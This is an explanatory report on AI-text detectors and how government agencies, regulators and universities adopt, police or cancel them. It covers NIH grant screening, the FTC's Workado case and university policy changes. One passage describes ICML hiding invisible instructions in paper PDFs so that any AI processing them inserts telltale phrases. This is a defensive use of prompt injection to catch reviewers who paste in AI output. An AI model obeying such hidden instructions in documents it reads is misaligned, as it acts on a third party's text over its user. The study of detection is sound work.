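# AI-text detectors in agencies, schools and workplaces: how institutions rely on them and how people respond

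## What AI-text detectors measure and what institutions use them for

An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely it is that an AI system wrote a text. Universities use detectors on student essays, and government agencies, publishers and employers use them on texts people submit. Many of these institutions also have rules about AI use, ranging from bans to a requirement to declare it. In response, some writers avoid AI, some declare it, and some edit the output or switch to another model. Others keep a process record (drafts, version history or keystroke logs) to show how a text came about in case someone accuses them.

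AI-text detectors existed before ChatGPT. OpenAI released one in 2019 to identify output from its GPT-2 model and reported 95% accuracy, which later evaluations did not confirm, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers regularly used detectors. Turnitin, which many universities already used to check for plagiarism, added a detector in April 2023. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, with a transition period for older systems. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the output must also be detectable, according to Conventus Law.

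### Four ways of recognising AI text

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) describe the usual method in *Hitting a Moving Target*. The developer collects texts that people wrote before 2022, when few of them had access to a capable language model, and has a language model rewrite each one. The developer then trains a neural network to tell the originals from the rewrites. The network will use any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to style, such as length. AI answers tend to be longer than human ones, so Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length to keep a classifier from doing well just by measuring length.

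A good classifier is right more than 99% of the time on texts that resemble its training set. Its accuracy falls as companies release new models, people's own writing changes, and some users run AI text through a humanizer, a tool sold to rewrite text so that detectors score it as human. Retraining is slow, and Ren and colleagues point out that new human examples are hard to collect because nobody can be sure that a human wrote a text from 2026.

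Another family of methods measures how predictable a text's wording is, and needs no labelled examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester can run a text through one and record how likely each word was, given the words before it. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is lower when the wording is more predictable. If every word had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Baidya and colleagues found that chatbot text has systematically lower perplexity than human text.

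Several tools refine this approach. Binoculars compares the scores of two related language models, as *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) notes. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and checks whether its probability falls, which according to *Sem-Detect* (2026) tends to happen when a model wrote the original. All of these tools can misjudge human writing, because people write predictable prose too. The University of Melbourne's staff guide, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, warns that formulaic writing may raise the risk of a false result. Turnitin's product is a trained classifier, but the guide describes it as searching for "highly predictable language patterns", so trained classifiers and tools that measure predictability overlap in practice.

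A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider builds into its output so that someone can recognise the output later. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, sets out the best-known scheme. Before the model picks each word, a secret key splits the vocabulary into green words and red words, and the model leans towards green. A reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recompute the colours and count. If the split is even, unmarked text should come out about half green, and for a text of T words with G green ones the test statistic is

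z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

which is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. Puccetti's unmarked sample has 51 green words out of 91, which gives a z of 1.15. The marked sample has 72 out of 100 and a z of 4.4. That is above the threshold of 4, and unmarked text would score so high only about five times in a million. Length does much of the work here. A 25-word snippet with the same 72% of green words would reach only 2.2 and pass as unmarked.

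*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic use a more elaborate scheme, SynthID-Text, in Gemini and Claude, and that OpenAI has its own, textGrain. Few people can check text for these watermarks yet. OpenAI admits researchers and expert organisations case by case, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible bodies, including regulators, media and educational organisations. Even for those with access, a missing watermark proves little, because the text may be short, come from another company's model, or have had some of its words changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

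The hidden-instruction test places invisible text in a document that the institution supplies, telling any AI that processes it to include telltale phrases in its output. It works only where the writer has to respond to such a document. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used the test on its peer reviewers. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review is very unlikely to contain both by coincidence. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

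The ICML organisers admit that the test is easy to get around. It catches reviewers who give the PDF to a chatbot and paste in the answer, and may catch nobody else. The organisers call it watermarking, which can be confusing because the mark is in the document that the reviewer receives and doesn't require the AI company's help. Others use such tests too. The Transmitter (2026) quotes a critic who thinks such tests put too much blame on reviewers for the wider problems of peer review.

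### Scores, thresholds and 1,000 essays

A detector gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the text is flagged as AI-written. Scores from different products measure different things. The classifiers that Baidya and colleagues tested return a probability between 0 and 1 that AI wrote the text. Turnitin's score is the percentage of the text that the software predicts is AI-generated, and the University of Melbourne gives 20% as the threshold.

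Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all submitted texts that are AI-written. It doesn't depend on the detector, and usually nobody knows it. The table uses Turnitin's own figures from 2023, a detection rate of 84.2% and a false positive rate of 0.7%, and an assumed base rate of 10%.

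| 1,000 essays | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| A person wrote it | 6 | 894 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold would clear some of the 6 flagged human essays but also miss some of the 84 flagged AI essays. The mix of flags also depends on the share of essays written by AI, even if the software stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector would flag about 8 of them and about 7 human essays.

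A detector's stated false positive rate can be measured or calculated. Turnitin measured its rate by running its detector on 800,000 papers from before 2019, which it could safely assume were written by humans, so the rate describes papers like those. A watermark provider can often calculate the rate instead, from how often unmarked text would match a random key. Dao and colleagues found that this calculation averages over all the keys a provider might draw, while in practice the provider draws one and keeps it. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the remaining one flags 10% of it, the stated rate would be the average, 1%, but a provider with the bad key would flag one human text in ten.

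### Three uses that need different accuracy

An editor with 1,000 manuscripts may use a detector only to decide which ones to read closely. With the table's numbers, that leaves 90 to read. The 6 human authors among them lose nothing as long as the editor judges their texts afresh, but an editor who has seen the score may read signs of AI into them. The main drawback is that nobody checks the 16 AI texts the detector misses.

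When a flag is used as evidence against one person, the 6 become the main problem. The University of Melbourne tells its staff that a high score alone does not justify even an allegation. Staff must first find other evidence, such as invented references or a sharp break from the student's earlier work, and they may ask the student for drafts and notes.

Estimating AI use across a population is different again, because the researcher does not have to be right about any single text. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of texts that the detector flags is

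S = bD + (1 − b)F, and so b = (S − F) ÷ (D − F)

In the table, S is about 9%, and the formula recovers the base rate of 10%. A mediocre detector is good enough for this purpose if the researcher knows D and F and both still hold for the texts being studied. However, D and F can become outdated as human writing changes. Ren and colleagues trained an established population method on scientific abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It attributed 15.1% of the sentences to AI, when the true figure was presumably close to zero. Scientists' style had changed over the decade, and the method misclassified some of the newer writing as AI-generated.

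### What the rules ask, and what counts as "AI-written"

A ban forbids AI use. A limited permission allows some uses and forbids others. A disclosure rule requires writers to state whether and how they used AI, but does not by itself restrict that use.

ICML had two policies on the use of language models in peer review in 2026. Policy A banned them from every stage of reviewing but allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and to polish a finished review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or to draft the review. According to PPC Land, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that publish deep fakes or AI text of public interest to label them visibly, and separately requires providers to add machine-readable marks.

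Whether a flag shows a violation depends on which of these policies applies. Where AI use is banned, a correct flag is enough. Under Policy B it is weak evidence, because reviews that a model polished and reviews that a model drafted may both score high, and only the drafted ones break the rule. Under a disclosure rule, authors break the rule by not declaring AI use, so somebody has to compare the flags with the declarations. The disclosure gap is the difference between the share of texts that show signs of AI use and the share whose authors declare it.

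Much writing is now partly AI-written, which complicates detection and its uses. People draft, translate, polish and edit with the same tool. Anthropic concedes in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the watermark cannot separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote every sentence of the original, because Claude chose all the words. A grammar check may change too few words for the watermark to register. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) had warned press officers that using AI to clean up a human draft could mark it as AI-written. By Anthropic's account, that risk is real for translation and heavy editing but slight for proofreading. Someone who takes a whole argument from a chatbot and writes it out in their own words leaves no watermark.

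Classifiers have a version of the same problem. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human text, AI text and AI-edited human text on one set of stylistic measures, and found that models leave a consistent pattern when they write text but not when they edit it. The wording of the law doesn't help much either. Article 50(2) exempts systems that "perform an assistive function for standard editing", but Puccetti, writing before the Commission issued its guidelines, noted that the Act does not define an assistive purpose. A rule that names particular tasks, as ICML's does, is at least clear to the people who have to follow it, though detectors cannot enforce it task by task.

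### What each kind of evidence can show about behaviour

Official documents are the best source for what a rule requires and which tools an institution has adopted, but they are much weaker evidence of what people do. For example, Melbourne's guidance is that staff should not base an allegation on a detector score, but the guidance doesn't show whether they comply.

Accuracy tests measure how often a detector errs on texts whose origin the testers know. They can show that a humanizer works, for example, but not how many students use one. Error rates can be combined with assumptions about base rates and penalties to calculate how strongly a flag indicates AI use, or which response would benefit people most, though people do not always choose that response. Readers who doubt an assumption can change it and redo the calculation.

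Experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause and effect. Researchers can randomly assign a warning or a ban and compare what people do with and without it, though usually over a short period and with low stakes. Records from deployed systems show how people behave when they face real penalties, but only the behavior those systems can detect. For example, ICML's hidden phrases helped identify reviewers who pasted in AI output, but not those who rewrote it.

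Surveys can cover motives and private habits, but they depend on people admitting to things that may be against the rules. Sales figures provide a check on survey answers because they show that people are paying for humanizers, though not why. Case files from hearings, appeals and courts give the fullest account of how a flag led to an accusation and how the accused person responded. These files come mostly from people who contested the accusation, so they can't be used to estimate how common false accusations are.

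## Official documents: how government agencies use, require and police detectors

A funding agency may run AI-text detectors on the applications it receives, and a university regulator may advise on whether to trust them. Consumer protection agencies act against sellers who exaggerate their detectors' accuracy. Lawmakers can require AI companies to mark their output or to offer the public a way to check it.

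### The NIH and AI-written grant applications

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research in the US, is the clearest case of an agency using detection itself. It announced its policy, NOT-OD-25-132, in July 2025 and has applied it to applications due from 25 September 2025. Its immediate concern was the volume of applications, as NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled some principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, to submit more than 40 separate applications in a single round.

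The NIH policy bars applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are. NIH does not regard such applications as the applicants' original ideas, and *Apply Responsibly* (2025), its short explanation for researchers, adds that NIH will not consider them. The policy also limits each investigator to six applications per year.

NIH accepts AI help "for limited aspects or in specific circumstances", but neither document defines "substantially". Reminders that NIH (2026) issued in May with the Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees misconduct cases, list editing and polishing among acceptable uses, subject to the policies of funders and institutions. An application that an AI agent wrote from start to finish is clearly not allowed. It is much less clear whether a scientist may give a model detailed notes and have it draft the background section,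 and a single section judged to be substantially developed by AI is enough to bar the whole application.

NIH wrote that it "will continue to employ the latest technology in detection of AI-generated content" to find these applications. The word "continue" implies that it was already doing so. NIH has not disclosed which tool it uses, what threshold it applies or how often the tool flags human-written applications. It also has not said whether staff review a flag before NIH rejects an application, or whether applicants can see and contest the score. There are no public figures for rejections or misconduct referrals under the policy. In its May 2026 reminders, NIH says only that it has "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools, and does not mention a detector.

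The missing error rate matters because NIH reviews so many applications. It reviewed 33,640 for its May 2026 round. If people had written all of them, a detector with the 0.7% false positive rate that Turnitin reported in 2023 would still have flagged about 235. NIH's actual figure could be higher or lower, and the agency may not screen every application.

### What a flag could lead to

The penalties are heavier once NIH has awarded the money. If it detects AI at that stage, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity. NIH does not have to wait for a finding of misconduct before it disallows costs, withholds future awards, or suspends or terminates the grant.

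A detector score would do little to support a finding of research misconduct, which generally means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Using AI is not in itself any of these. In the May 2026 reminders, NIH gives examples of AI use that could qualify, such as presenting invented references as real or copying substantial portions of text without disclosure. A score might prompt an investigation, but an investigator can check a reference list or find the source of a copied passage without a detector.

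The reason for the bar is originality, but a detector measures wording. A scientist who has an original idea and lets a model write it up may therefore get a high score.

NIH's worry about originality has some empirical support. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained all the proposals, funded or not, that two large US universities had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with start dates from 2021 to 2025. They also collected the abstracts of all grants that the two agencies awarded over the same period. They estimated from the wording of each abstract what share of its sentences a language model had modified, then compared each investigator's more AI-assisted abstracts with the same person's less assisted ones. The more assisted abstracts were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before.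 Among NIH awards, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a fall of about 4 percentile points in distinctiveness.

The convergence seems to be in the ideas rather than the wording, because distinctiveness scores hardly moved when the researchers had an AI model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The difference is a modest average across many grants, so it cannot show whether any particular proposal is unoriginal.

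In the same data, applicants may have had something to gain from using AI. At NIH, high AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher than low involvement, again comparing proposals from the same investigator. There was no significant link at NSF. Qian and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An investigator might, for instance, use AI more on the proposals they care most about. Most of the proposals also predate the NIH policy, so they show the incentive applicants had when it was introduced, not how they responded to it.

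Abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two groups, one with almost no AI involvement and another with AI involvement typically in roughly 10–15% of sentences. If full applications look similar, much of the AI use in applications to NIH falls in the grey area between polishing and substantial development, and the number of rejections would depend heavily on the threshold. The estimates rely on a model of AI text built from GPT-3.5 rewrites, which is a weakness because newer systems write differently.

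### The cap of six applications

The cap works without a detector. NIH only has to count the applications that name each investigator, so someone who would have sent 40 can send only six, whether or not AI wrote them. The cap can't mistake human writing for AI writing, but it does restrict prolific scientists who write everything themselves. There are few of them, since NIH found that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024.

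The count includes new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, and projects with several principal investigators. Training and conference grants are exempt. The "calendar year" follows NIH's review rounds. The 2027 allowance covers due dates from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027, according to *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026), which the University of California, San Francisco wrote for its own researchers.

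The cap has not brought the total down. In September 2026, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round, before the small business deadlines. The previous record, 33,640 in May 2026, also came after the cap took effect. To cope, most review panels now discuss 30–35% of applications, down from about half. NIH did not attribute the new record to AI or any other cause. The cap affects about one applicant in a hundred, so it was never likely to reduce the total much, and it cannot stop thousands of researchers from each using AI to send in one extra proposal.

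### Certifying, disclosing and the limits of word counts

Universities have added their own checks. UCSF requires principal investigators to certify, before a proposal goes to NIH, that it consists of their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section. The certification does not depend on software either. Investigators must interpret "substantially" themselves, and they have more to answer for if NIH later disagrees.

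NIH encourages applicants to describe clearly how they used AI, and promises not to raise concerns about use that follows responsible practice. Disclosure therefore looks fairly safe for applicants who used a model to tidy up sentences. Applicants who used AI more heavily have the least reason to disclose it, though their disclosures would be the most informative. A full description could be grounds for rejection, whereas if they say nothing, they face only the unknown risk of detection.

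It is too early to tell whether the bar has changed how people write. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 27% at NIH, 52% at NSF and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder. By 2026 it had dropped well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still rising at NIH.

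Review takes months, so many of the grants in the data started as applications before the policy began, and the comparison can't show that the NIH bar has failed. The falls elsewhere are also hard to interpret, because newer models may use fewer of the telltale words, and authors who know which words researchers are counting may avoid them. Naser warns against treating such counts as a stable measure of AI use when making policy. The same caution applies to an agency that screens individual applications with a detector.

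### Regulators of universities and exams

Education regulators oversee the institutions that judge individual essays, but do not have to judge essays themselves. The regulators in England and Australia are steering institutions towards assessments that don't depend on detection.

Between June and September 2026, the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, and Advance HE, a higher education charity, gathered the views of more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions through roundtables, interviews and an online survey. The resulting report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), concludes that detection tools "do not consistently and reliably identify AI use". This conclusion draws on existing evidence, since the project did not test any detectors. The OfS also finds that it is usually impossible to establish conclusively whether a student has followed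 their institution's AI policy. Students are often unsure what the policy allows.

As a remedy, the OfS favours what it calls secure assessment, which is designed to prevent students from using AI. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post by officials of the two organisations, gives exams, presentations, performances and practical assessments as examples. Many students were frustrated that their institutions did not seem able to tell human work from AI work, and some felt pressure to use AI because they saw it as the most reliable route to a good grade. If those students are typical, weak detection misses some AI use and also pushes other students towards using AI.

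Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) presented the research as a statement of the regulator's expectations, but the OfS's own wording is softer. Its officials write that institutions and academics are best placed to decide how to respond, and that heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation. The OfS has also published a guide to effective practice, because participants asked how its conditions of registration, the rules that institutions must meet, apply to AI. Neither the research nor the guide bans detectors, but a university that punished a student mainly on a detector score would find it hard to cite the OfS in its defence.

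Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) has taken a similar direction. Its guide to assessment reform builds on the action plans that all Australian universities gave it in July 2024. According to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, the guide assumes that universities will have to live with AI and design their assessments accordingly. The article contrasts this with contract cheating, where students pay someone else to write their work. TEQSA had hoped that legislation and the courts would put the sellers out of business. That approach is much less promising for general-purpose chatbots, which students may also use legitimately. TEQSA also collects case studies and other resources on AI, which its *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* listing describes as examples "not intended as guidance".

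Rules for school exams in the UK are more permissive about detectors. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards, lets teachers use them on coursework as one source of evidence, alongside what they know of the student's other work. It warns that detectors give lower scores to AI text that a student has amended. Teachers have to confirm that coursework is the student's own before they submit it, so they need some way to judge who wrote it. They also usually know the student's writing, unlike a university marker with 200 anonymous scripts.

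### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) became involved because Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as 98.3% accurate. Workado offered unlimited use for $49 a month between September 2023 and August 2024.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model behind the company's product was a free one that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half generated by ChatGPT. Workado did no training of its own and did not test the model on the kind of text its customers submitted. The 98.3% figure came from the students' own test on academic text, but Workado advertised it for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and for output from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

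The students had also published results for non-academic text, and these were much worse.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy in the developers' tests on non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Detection rate in those tests (share of AI texts identified) | 53.2% |

People often confuse the detection rate with accuracy, which counts human texts as well as AI ones. When the FTC announced the proposed settlement, it gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but the complaint treats that figure as a detection rate.

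The difference affects how bad the product looks. If both figures came from the same test, and half the texts in it were human and half AI, an overall accuracy of 74.5% would mean that the detector classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, for a false positive rate of roughly 4%. The FTC's complaint compares the tool to a coin toss, which is fair if the only question is whether it catches AI text. But a coin toss would also flag half of all human writers, and this detector probably flagged far fewer, though it was still a poor basis for accusing anyone.

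Workado advertised to people who wanted to avoid a flag as well as people who wanted to find AI text. It warned that a flag could affect how professors grade essays, and it offered rewrites of flagged passages. By April 2024 it was promising that a "pro version" could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". It was therefore selling a detector and a humanizer as one product, and any fear the detector's scores caused would have helped it sell the rewriting.

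The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC gave the order final approval in August 2025 by a 3–0 vote. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement and must file compliance reports for several years. The FTC's summary of the terms does not include a fine.

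The order binds only Workado and sets no minimum accuracy for detectors. A company could sell a detector that is right 60% of the time if it advertised that accuracy honestly. But the case rests on the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices, which applies to other sellers too, so in practice any seller's accuracy claim needs support from tests on the kind of text customers will submit. Buyers can ask to see those tests. NIH has published no such evidence for the technology it uses on grant applications, and the FTC's order does not require it to.

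### Laws on marking and detection tools

Several governments have tried to make AI output easier to recognise at the source. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to a law about detectors. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free tool that checks whether content came from their system, and to embed hidden information in that content about its origin. In 2025 the legislature moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026. The duties cover images, video and audio but not text, so the Act gives teachers or editors no new way to check an essay.

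Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on the same day, does cover text. It requires AI companies to mark the text their systems generate, but it does not require universities or employers to look for those marks. The Act separately requires labels on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception will cover much of what newspapers and publishers produce with AI.

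China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text. In specified situations, providers must add a visible label to generated text, for example at its beginning or end. They must also put a hidden label in the metadata of files, which is lost when someone copies the words into a new document. Users can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

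The Chinese rules go further than the other two on detection by third parties. Online platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If they find no label but detect other traces of AI generation, they must tell readers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. For plain text, that can mean a public notice based on a detector's result. The measures also forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so. This ban could affect humanizers that strip labels, but it is less clear whether it covers those that only reword text.

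## Official documents: how schools and universities adopt, restrict and cancel detectors

Regulators in England and Australia let universities decide whether to use detectors. Some universities provide a detector to all their instructors, while others forbid staff to use one. Many have changed their minds since Turnitin added its detector in April 2023. Secondary schools buy detectors too, and teachers sometimes use one that their school has not bought.

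### From a flag to a hearing

The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* describes a typical arrangement, in which the university gives instructors a detector called Pangram. Instructors who use it through Canvas, the online coursework system, get a score for every essay. They can instead scan only the essays they find suspicious. That may feel less like surveillance to students, but the instructor's biases can affect whose work gets scanned.

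After a high score, the instructor should look for other evidence and then talk to the student, asking questions without yet making an accusation. Chicago suggests asking how the student researched and revised the essay, and having them explain specific passages. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* adds that starting this conversation in person or by video usually works better than starting it by email.

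If the concern remains, a Chicago instructor can report an undergraduate to the Office of College Community Standards, which contacts the student and gives them a chance to respond. The office can resolve the case informally, issue a warning or put the student on probation. It can also refer the case to a disciplinary committee, which may clear the student or impose penalties up to expulsion. At some universities a hearing board decides, and a few students then take their case to court.

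Students often never see their scores. At the University of Melbourne, only staff can see Turnitin's percentage and the passages it highlights, which the university attributes to "system constraints". Since July 2024, Turnitin has also hidden scores below 20% from instructors, showing an asterisk instead, because false positives are more common in that range, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). Showing students their scores might let them explain a high one before anyone accused them, but it could also let some keep editing AI text until the score fell.

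In secondary schools, one teacher may handle the whole process. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes how John Grady, a literature teacher at Shaker Heights High School in Ohio, runs every essay through the detector GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, Grady checks the revision history. If it shows few edits and little time spent writing, he asks the student about the result. He estimates that students who did use AI admit it about 75% of the time. Those who admit it rewrite the work for less credit.

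A teacher in Maryland lowered a 17-year-old's grade after a program gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Taken at face value, that score meant she had probably written the text herself. The student had sent the teacher a message asking them to try another detector, but the teacher later told her mother that they had never seen it. After meeting the mother, the teacher no longer believed that the student had used AI. The school district had not paid for the tool and advises its staff not to rely on detectors.

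### How much a score can count for

Turnitin tells its customers not to act against a student on the basis of a score alone, and none of the universities discussed here allows it. Some Chinese universities come closer to relying on the score alone, because they set a maximum AI score for theses.

Chicago and Melbourne accept a score as supporting evidence. Davis (2026) told instructors at Washington State University (WSU) in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that they could not base a case on a detector alone, and that the university no longer endorsed any detector. Other universities give scores no weight. Harvard's Bok Center lists AI checkers among "non-actionable" signs of AI use in its *Guidance for Faculty on Addressing AI-Related Academic Integrity Issues*. Curtin University in Perth, Australia, does not permit educators to use third-party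 detection software (*GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026*, 2026).

| University | Detector provided | What a score can support |
|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | Pangram | A conversation, or a finding if there is other evidence |
| University of Melbourne | Turnitin | A search for evidence, or an allegation if that search finds some |
| WSU | None since February 2026 | No case on its own |
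| Curtin University | None since January 2026 | Nothing |

The protection students get from a rule against relying on a detector score alone depends on what else counts as evidence. An instructor and a student can both read the source behind a plagiarism match, but Mount Royal University, in Calgary, objects that an AI score gives them nothing to check. It also warns that an instructor who has seen a high score is more likely to treat formulaic prose as a sign of AI. That prose may have raised the score, so counting both could mean counting much the same evidence twice.

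An invented reference is better evidence than a detector score, because anyone can check whether the source exists without knowing the score. At Curtin, submitting fabricated references is misconduct whether or not the student used AI, so a case about them doesn't need a detector.

Mount Royal decides misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a violation must be more likely than not. Its working group on AI in teaching argues that a detector score cannot meet this standard, partly because nobody knows the base rate. In August 2026 the group advised instructors to avoid detectors, and it is preparing a recommendation to switch off Turnitin's detector. It accepts that a flag could at best open an inquiry, but thinks even this use makes instructors more suspicious and students more defensive.

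### The Washington State memo

WSU's memo of 11 February 2026 is unusual because it reports the outcomes of cases as well as the rules. The university cancelled Turnitin's detector but kept the company's plagiarism checker. Davis, the vice provost who sent the memo, gave four reasons, one of which was that other large research universities, including UC Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington, had already barred the detector from academic integrity cases.

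WSU used Turnitin on 148,547 assessments in the fall term of 2024. Davis applied a false positive rate of 1%, the lower end of the 1–2% that the memo attributes to Turnitin, and concluded that the detector had probably flagged almost 1,485 assessments wrongly.

That calculation applies the rate to every assessment, although only human-written work can produce a false positive. If AI wrote 30% of the assessments, about 104,000 were human-written, and a 1% rate would produce about 1,040 false positives. The choice of rate makes a bigger difference. The 0.7% that Turnitin measured in 2023 would produce about 730, and 2% would produce about 2,080. All of these are large numbers for one term at one university, but the memo does not report how many assessments Turnitin flagged or how many flags led to an accusation.

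The second reason was that the hearing boards had reported growing distress and anger among students whom instructors had accused because of false positives. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the boards' cases about inappropriate AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted no evidence besides a detector result.

Some of the third of accused students in this group may have used AI, since the boards decided only that a score was not enough evidence. The memo doesn't give the number of cases, so the 33% could be 5 out of 15 or 100 out of 300. It does show that instructors often brought a case without finding other evidence. Davis describes the no-sole-evidence rule as existing policy. If the rule was in force throughout those years, it protected students from a finding against them, but they still had to go through a hearing.

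WSU's third reason is that only instructors could see the score. Students did not know that a detector had flagged their work, so they could not raise the issue with the instructor first.

The memo also discourages instructors from using other detectors, because uploading student work to an outside company could breach privacy law or students' intellectual property rights. WSU does not want instructors to rely on their own judgment either. Davis cites research in which even people who were good at spotting AI text wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as AI, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its software.

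### Why universities reach different decisions

The first cancellations came within months of the detector's release. Vanderbilt University (2023) switched it off that August, arguing that detection was already very difficult and would become harder as AI improved. Montclair State followed in November, and the University of British Columbia never turned it on.

The University of Waterloo, in Canada, dropped Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025 after consulting associate deans and several committees. Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English. When the university's technology staff tested the detector, it more than once rated human-written text as 100% AI-generated. The university did not publish the number of texts tested, so it is unclear how often such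 errors occur. The price, which Waterloo had to pay in US dollars, was another reason for the decision.

Curtin University switched off its Turnitin AI detector on all campuses on 1 January 2026. *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), a notice to students, explains the change as a way of "fostering trust and clarity" and improving assessment, and does not mention error rates. The university's guide for educators is blunter, calling a ban on AI in unsupervised work "inadvisable" because staff cannot reliably detect violations, and telling them to "only set rules you can realistically enforce".

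The University of New England, also in Australia, turned off its detector in February 2026 because new assessment rules had made it unnecessary. Students there may use AI freely in learning tasks, and they complete the tasks that verify their knowledge under controlled conditions, so even a perfect detector would be of little use.

The University of Melbourne still uses the Turnitin detector that Waterloo and Curtin dropped. It argues that much of the criticism concerns poor-quality free online detectors, and that critics wrongly assume a high score leads automatically to an allegation. It also trusts Turnitin's training data, which include about two decades of student writing and were deliberately chosen to cover second-language writers. Melbourne refers to "significant benefits" from the detector but does not list them.

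Melbourne's first argument doesn't apply to Waterloo's findings, because staff there found the errors in Turnitin itself. The second argument is stronger, but it depends on staff following the procedure. WSU had a similar safeguard, and its hearing boards still received cases that consisted only of a score. Melbourne has not published comparable figures, so there is no way to tell whether its staff do better.

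### The dispute over student papers

Some universities have left Turnitin, or are considering leaving, for a reason unrelated to accuracy. *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026), from Arcadia University in Pennsylvania, describes an unusually quick reversal. After a pilot in spring 2026 and 13 staff workshops, the university said it would renew the detector for the coming academic year. It then let the contract lapse on legal advice, and the service stopped in June.

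Arcadia objected to new terms that would let Turnitin use student papers to build its products, including AI products, permanently and without payment. Turnitin would keep this right even after Arcadia stopped being a customer. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reported in August that the University of Southampton had declined to renew its contract over the same issue, and that Turnitin denied the accusations. In November, Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported that University College London was also among the British universities reviewing their use of such tools.

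The new terms do not seem to apply to every customer yet. *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism* (Reilly, 2026) reported that Queen's University in Canada said Turnitin had promised not to change its licence before 1 September 2027. The dispute also complicates one of Melbourne's arguments, because Melbourne thinks the archive of student papers sets Turnitin's detector apart from competitors.

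### How many schools use detectors, and what they pay

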